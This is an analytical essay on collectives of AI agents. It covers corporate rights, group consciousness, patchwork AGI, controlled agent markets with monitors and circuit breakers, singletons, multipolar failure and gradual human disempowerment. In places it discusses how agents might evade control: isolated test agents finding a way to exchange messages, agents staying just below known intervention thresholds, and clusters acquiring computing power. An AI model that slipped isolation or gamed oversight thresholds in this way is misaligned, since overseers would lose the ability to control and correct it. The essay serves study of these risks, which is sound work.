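Companies can own property and go to court, though hardly anyone thinks they have feelings. They have these rights mainly because it is useful to people. If an A-corp couldn't own anything, its victims would have nothing to seize, and if it couldn't make contracts, its suppliers would have nobody to sue. List defends giving rights to group agents on similar grounds. Such rights can be as narrow as their purpose requires. A company may need a right to defend itself in court, but it doesn't follow that it should be able to vote, or that closing it down wrongs it.

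Arbel and colleagues likewise do not claim that AI agents are conscious. Moral standing can also exist without responsibility. Newborn babies and rabbits matter morally but can't be at fault for anything. So a court could decide whether to fine an A-corp without deciding whether it can suffer, and refusing to fine it wouldn't show that it can't.

If AI systems turned out to be conscious, rights for companies might do little to protect them. Suppose each copy of Claude in the home-network story could suffer. The company's right to own property would not stop its manager from creating seventeen copies, giving them unpleasant work and deleting them twenty minutes later. Protecting the copies would require rules about the copies themselves, much as labour law protects workers from the companies that employ them.

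### Whether a group could be conscious

Could the company itself have experiences, in addition to those of its members? The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks materialists, who hold that everything about the mind depends on physical things, should take this possibility more seriously than they do. His 2015 paper is titled *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*.

Materialists generally accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens with very different bodies could be too. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent squid-like creatures whose brains are spread over limbs that can detach and swim around while communicating by light signals. If one of them behaved as cleverly as we do, it would be odd to deny that it was conscious just because its parts weren't touching.

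Like the squid, the United States is spread out, and its parts exchange huge amounts of information. It keeps track of its own population and finances, responds to threats, and makes statements about itself through its representatives. If consciousness comes from matter organised to do this sort of thing, a materialist who accepts that the squid is conscious but denies that the United States is has to explain the difference.

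One explanation is that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. Schwitzgebel finds this arbitrary. If tiny conscious creatures replaced some particles in your brain and did exactly the same work, you would talk about your experiences as before, and it would be strange if you no longer had any.

List offers a better reply in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018). He draws on Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on integration, the degree to which a system works as a whole that its separate parts can't account for. Brain cells affect one another constantly and in great detail, while people exchange a few words at a time. A country or company is therefore much less integrated than any of its members, and List concludes that it can be an agent without being conscious. This gives materialists a principled reason to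 treat the squid, whose limbs might be closely integrated, differently from the United States.

The reply depends on a theory that many scientists reject, and other theories could give different answers for groups of AI agents. Under integrated information theory, ordinary computers have very little consciousness whatever software they run, so the copies of Claude would have almost none. But some researchers think consciousness arises when a system broadcasts information to all its parts at once. On that view, a collective whose members all read from and write to one shared record might be a better candidate for consciousness than a company whose staff pass messages to one another.

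## General intelligence as the property of a network: the long-term outlook

A group can do things that none of its members can do alone, whether or not it has experiences of its own. A company of thousands can design an airliner, for example, which no single engineer could do. If AI comes to exceed human ability in nearly every field, it might do so as one extremely capable system or as a network of fairly ordinary ones.

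### Many minds or one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a network a *collective superintelligence*. The entry for this term on the EA Forum, an online discussion site, repeats his definition: many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general fields. This is a high bar, because current cognitive systems include large companies and whole scientific fields. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest a more concrete standard for superintelligence. It should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in about a tenth of the time.

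Bostrom's example of a *loosely integrated* collective is a planet with a million times Earth's population and ordinary communications. If one scientist as gifted as Newton appears among every ten billion people, about 700,000 of them would be alive at the same time, but they would still have to read one another's papers to share ideas. If better technology let them share more of their thinking, they could become *tightly integrated* and eventually form a single mind, perhaps without a definite point at which that happened.

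It isn't obvious how much 700,000 Newtons would achieve. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blamed scientists' limited attention for one another's work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. AI agents read quickly, so limited attention may hold them back less, but hard problems would slow them down too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the pace of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They add that a company could probably run 18 times as many artificial researchers within weeks, though physical experiments would take as long as ever.

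### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a network of agents might reach this level before any single agent does, and call the result *patchwork AGI*. Both this paper and *From AGI to ASI* come from Google DeepMind.

A network of AI agents could, for example, prepare a report on a company's finances. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the request. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth, which can run code, to look for trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. With enough agents and skills, such a network might handle almost any task.

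General ability could grow slowly as new agents join, or arrive suddenly when someone releases a better orchestrator. If agents can find and hire one another, the network may not need an orchestrator. The network could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and pay people only for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building, Tomašev and colleagues still count the network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

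Most safety tests examine one system at a time, and all four agents in the example could pass a test that screens for general ability, because none of them has it alone. Testing every possible team is impractical. A hundred agents can form 3,921,225 different teams of four, which would take more than seven years to test at a minute each, and a new orchestrator could outdate the results. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the network itself. Overseers would record the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

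They expect a patchwork mainly because the best general models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists. Falling prices weaken this argument but don't remove it. If a job costs $100 with a general model and $10 with a specialist, and both prices fall fourfold each year, after four years the job will cost about 39 cents or 4 cents. Hardly anyone would bother to find a specialist for one such job, but a company with a million of them a day would still save about $350,000 daily.

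Individual models have also become much more capable since the paper appeared. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models still failed at software tasks that take a person three hours. Genewein and colleagues give far more demanding examples from 2026, in which AI moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and proposed a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. In the enzyme search, one general model filled every role. A network of generalists therefore seems more likely to arrive first than a network of narrow specialists.

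Even when agents are identical, testing them one by one can miss what they can do together, because they may have different access. If one copy can read the customer database and another can make payments, the two can do something together that neither could do alone.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose to let agents trade in a controlled market with several layers of protection:

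- The market's own rules would keep it partly separate from the internet, tie each agent to a legal owner and take deposits that agents lose if they cause harm. Fees would cover costs that agents impose on others. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay more than one that added something new.
- Each agent would have to meet minimum standards before it could join, such as resisting manipulation and stopping when told to.
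- Human overseers and automated monitors would watch the whole market, and circuit breakers would slow or halt trading after a sudden surge in activity.
- Outside the market, governments and insurers would deal with liability, standards and groups of agents that acquire too much power.

The layers protect people well only if they fail for different reasons, which is less likely if they all rely on the same model.

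Keeping the market separate may be hard because agents are useful for their effects on the outside world, and every channel that allows those effects can also let harm out. The OpenAI test agents that were meant to work apart found a way to exchange 70,000 messages. Safe agents may also lose business to faster and cheaper ones that skip the checks. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, but admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

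They also suggest that a market may be easier to govern than a single mind, because transactions are easier to regulate than thoughts. This is plausible for payments and permissions, but less so for long exchanges of messages, which people can record but not read in full. A market also needs some central systems, such as a register of agents, which a powerful company or the agents themselves might capture.

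### Automated firms and teams of copies

Genewein and colleagues think some networks, such as fully automated companies, could plausibly become group agents in List and Pettit's sense. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people, so information has to pass through layers of managers. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which removes one reason for hierarchies and makes it more practical to direct a huge organisation centrally. Markets of agents could also work very quickly, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question which arrangement will suit which situation.

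Genewein and colleagues trace the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copies of one model can work in parallel, as they did when they read different stretches of viral DNA, but nobody yet knows how much such a uniform group can gain beyond that. Today's agents often specialise only by being given different prompts, and the researchers think the gains of AI collectives often come from dividing up the work.

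If agents did specialise more deeply, the savings could compound. Suppose specialisation makes a collective's work 10% cheaper, and the collective spends the savings on more agents, which allows further specialisation. After ten such rounds, it could do almost three times as much work for the same money. But every round would have to cut costs by another 10%, and coordination costs grow with the size of the group.

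Uniform groups may face a further limit. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. They suggest that a large collective might still far exceed human ability. That seems right for problems that existing concepts can solve, but if a problem requires a new concept that no single copy can form, it's unclear why a million copies could form it together.

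### Whether past leaps in intelligence were social

Evans and colleagues think the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence were social. In their account, primate intelligence grew with group size. Language then let people build on existing knowledge without having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored this knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could help run a grain economy without understanding it. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, some of which will split into copies, divide up a problem and combine the results.

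The primate example fits this argument badly. The evidence usually given for it is that primates in larger groups have larger brains for their size. Group life may have caused the change, but individual brains improved as part of it. Human brains are also more than three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak as people do. Human success probably depended on both culture and individual brains that could use it.

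Writing and bureaucracy are better examples, since brains have changed little in the last 5,000 years while societies have learned to do far more. But people had to improve their organisations because they could not redesign their brains, so it is risky to extend the pattern to AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that human genes change slowly, while developers can quickly change an AI's code and design, so individual upgrades could matter much more for AI than they have in recent human history.

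Evans and colleagues could reply that even the largest model learned from the writing of millions of people, and that its discoveries still have to pass through laboratories, companies and courts. This is a good reason to expect AI to remain tied to society, but it doesn't show that the most capable systems will be collective.

### The case for a single system

Groups can't easily match the speed of a fast single mind. *Superintelligence 5* argues that such a mind should be able to do nearly anything a comparable group can. Suppose a project takes one person 1,000 days, and 100 of those days are spent on steps that must be done one after another. A thousand people would still need just over 100 days, while one mind working 1,000 times faster would need one. The notes mention diversity as a possible exception, but add that a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times.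 But in practice, it's much easier to buy chips for 1,000 copies than to make one copy think 1,000 times faster.

Copying agents also allows a network to be both large and tightly integrated. A company can save an agent when it is working especially well and start new copies from that point, as *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* proposes for computer simulations of human brains. Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems can average the changes that experience makes to their weights. This lets them share what they learn directly, while human colleagues have to explain things to one another.

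AI copies with identical weights can still have different goals, since two copies with different tasks may compete for the same money. A company that wants its copies to work together has to give them compatible instructions and check that the copies follow them.

The experimental evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Liu's tests of commercial models, a single agent did nearly as well as the best team and was far more efficient. But the enzyme search used about 950 agents, and Genewein and colleagues list tournaments in which many agents propose competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that public leaderboards score single models, so developers get publicity and investment for a better model but not for a better team. Researchers may therefore have put less effort into building good teams.

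On present evidence, very large groups of copies of a few strong general models seem more likely than either a single supermind or a varied society of agents. Such a group would be as large as Evans and colleagues predict, but it would have little of the variety that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend, and its members would tend to share the same faults.

### When one body decides for everyone

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) considers how far integration might go. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would be a singleton. A superintelligent machine could also be one, even if people hardly noticed it in daily life.

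A collective can be a singleton because the definition requires only one agency at the top, and there may be many agents with different aims below it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could form without anyone setting up a world government if all advanced agents came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread that required its followers to favour one another. Suppose that each year an agent loses 2 points by following the code and would gain 10 points from other followers' favours if everyone followed it. If that gain is proportional to the number of followers, an agent benefits from joining once more than a fifth of agents have joined, and the rest could then join out of self-interest.

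Copies of one AI model might come to act together through shared values without anyone planning it. If most governments and large companies relied on the same model, decisions around the world might become more alike. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to include this. List and Pettit would require more than shared values to call it a group agent, such as a procedure for reaching judgments and keeping them consistent.

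The great advantage of a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems. Two countries in an arms race may both want to stop, but neither dares to stop first, and a singleton could make both stop. The great danger is that the singleton could be bad. When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, and other countries can overtake it or show that something else works. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere to go and no example to follow, and surveillance might make its rule permanent.

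Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands into states and international bodies. That trend is suggestive at best, because large empires have also broken up and, as he notes, cryptography could make central control harder.

### Drift that nobody intends

Without a singleton, competition can lead a society to an outcome that none of its members wants. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Its example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade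 one person to leave the group.

His main example with AI is the "Production Web":

1. Companies buy software that advises their managers and later replaces them. Companies that don't buy it fall behind.
2. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, because people are too slow.
3. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone.
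4. Over time the companies have less need of people. They use up farmland, water and other things that people need to live.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves, whereas in the original, companies stop using banks. The result is the same, because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented that the structure of the market explains such outcomes better than individual firms' choices do.

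Putting a person in charge of a step may therefore change little. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each build a system to detect attacks and promise to retaliate with full force. A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether a machine launches the weapons or an officer does so on standing orders. Critch recommends designing AI systems that care about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure on them. He also thinks that some processes of this kind are good, such as competition among regulators to find better ways to control risks.

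An automated company can serve its owners faithfully and still harm everyone else, which partly explains why owners might let companies use up the water they drink. The rest of the explanation depends on how much being careful slows a company's growth. Suppose careful companies start with 90% of an economy and grow by 10% a year, while careless ones grow by 12%. After 14 years the careful companies still have about 87%. If the careless ones grow by 30% a year, the careful companies' share falls below half in the same time. The speed at which competition favours carelessness therefore depends on the gap in growth rates, and a modest tax or a cheaper safety method could slow the shift a great deal.

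### Gradual disempowerment

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom discussed ways the human world might end gradually. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later developed a version of this idea for AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power.

Economies and states have served people partly because they could not run without them. Employers have to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI can do the work, employers and governments lose these incentives. The losses reinforce one another, because automated companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and a state that depends on taxes from those companies will hesitate to restrain them.

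The harm could take more than one form. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which people lose their jobs and then can't afford what they need to survive. In Critch's story, people live very comfortably for years before they lose control. A monthly payment from the state would prevent the poverty on the first path, but it wouldn't restore people's bargaining power, because without jobs they can't strike.

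One objection to this argument is that people would still have votes. Pensioners do no paid work, yet many governments treat them well because they vote in large numbers. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that the officials and police who carry out the law are people too. The example still shows that economic usefulness isn't the only source of political power. It is much less certain that votes alone would be enough, since no society has tried relying on them alone.

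*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different problem. Gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. A society in serious trouble might not be able to keep building chip factories and power stations, and angry voters might shut down data centres long before they lost the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues, however, hold that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance in AI. Genewein and colleagues lend this some support, calculating that even if the best models stopped gaining new abilities, today's abilities could become cheap enough for companies to use almost everywhere. But falling costs also depend on better chips and further research, so a long enough interruption would still slow the process.

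### A largely automated economy in 2040

Suppose that by 2040 automated companies produce most of a country's food, electricity and medicine. A tax on these companies pays for public services and a monthly income for everyone. People still vote and own shares, and many work in care, teaching and inspection. This scenario isn't a forecast, but falling computing costs make it worth considering. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task falls by three quarters each year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Land, machines and energy will not get cheaper nearly as fast.

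A government planner could treat this network of companies as infrastructure, as an institution or as a partner:

| Role | What to watch | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | How many essential services depend on the same model, and how long each could run without it | A two-hour fault stops deliveries to every hospital |
| Institution | Who can change the rules, whether penalties reach someone who can act on them, and where the government gets its money | Human boards approve every proposal, and ten companies pay half of all tax |
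| Partner | Whether promises survive a change of model, and whether people still understand enough to set goals and refuse advice | A new model drops an agreement with farmers because nobody recorded the reason for it |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. Even thousands of human inspectors may not be in charge if agents choose what they look at and decide what to do with their reports. The inspectors are then closer to the hired people in Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork. A planner would learn more by counting how often people reject a proposal and tracking what happens next than by counting inspectors. Legal forms such as the A-corp could show who owns each company, but not whether the owners could still do without it.

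The frameworks' advice conflicts most sharply in an emergency. Suppose monitors notice that the agents that schedule food deliveries have formed a tight cluster and started to acquire computing power. Someone who thinks of the network as an institution would suspend the cluster until investigators understood it, while someone who thinks of it as infrastructure would ask how long shops could last without deliveries. If shops hold three days' food and the investigation takes five, the government can't safely use its legal power to suspend the agents. It could if shops held ten days' food, or if there were a simple backup system that people could operate.

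A common register of agents would make rules easier to enforce, but every company would then depend on it. The planner could keep several registers and check them against one another, though this would lead to more disputes about which record is right. Similarly, using a variety of models reduces the chance that everything fails at once, but makes it harder to coordinate deliveries or find out why an order went wrong.

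Secrecy is harder to reconcile with partnership. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the thresholds that trigger an intervention, because agents that know a limit can stay just below it. But partners need to know what they have agreed to and what would break the agreement. Tax authorities handle a similar problem by publishing the rules and penalties but not how they choose whom to audit. That would probably work here too, as long as an independent body could check that the hidden methods were fair.

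Deciding how long to keep the same system also involves a tradeoff. An AI that has planned hospital supplies for ten years may know which clinics exaggerate their needs and which doctors to call in a crisis. That knowledge makes it a better partner but also makes depending on it more dangerous. Replacing it every two years would limit its influence but might lose much of what it knows. A rival system could take over for one month each year, which would reveal what the usual system had failed to write down.

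Reserves seem the best place to start, because without them neither a regulator nor a voter can safely switch anything off. They are also what competition is most likely to remove. A country that stores ten days' food and trains people to run a backup will have higher costs than a neighbour that does neither, and its companies will complain about them. The planner may therefore need the neighbour to agree to hold reserves too, which is a small case of the coordination problem that Bostrom thought a singleton would solve.
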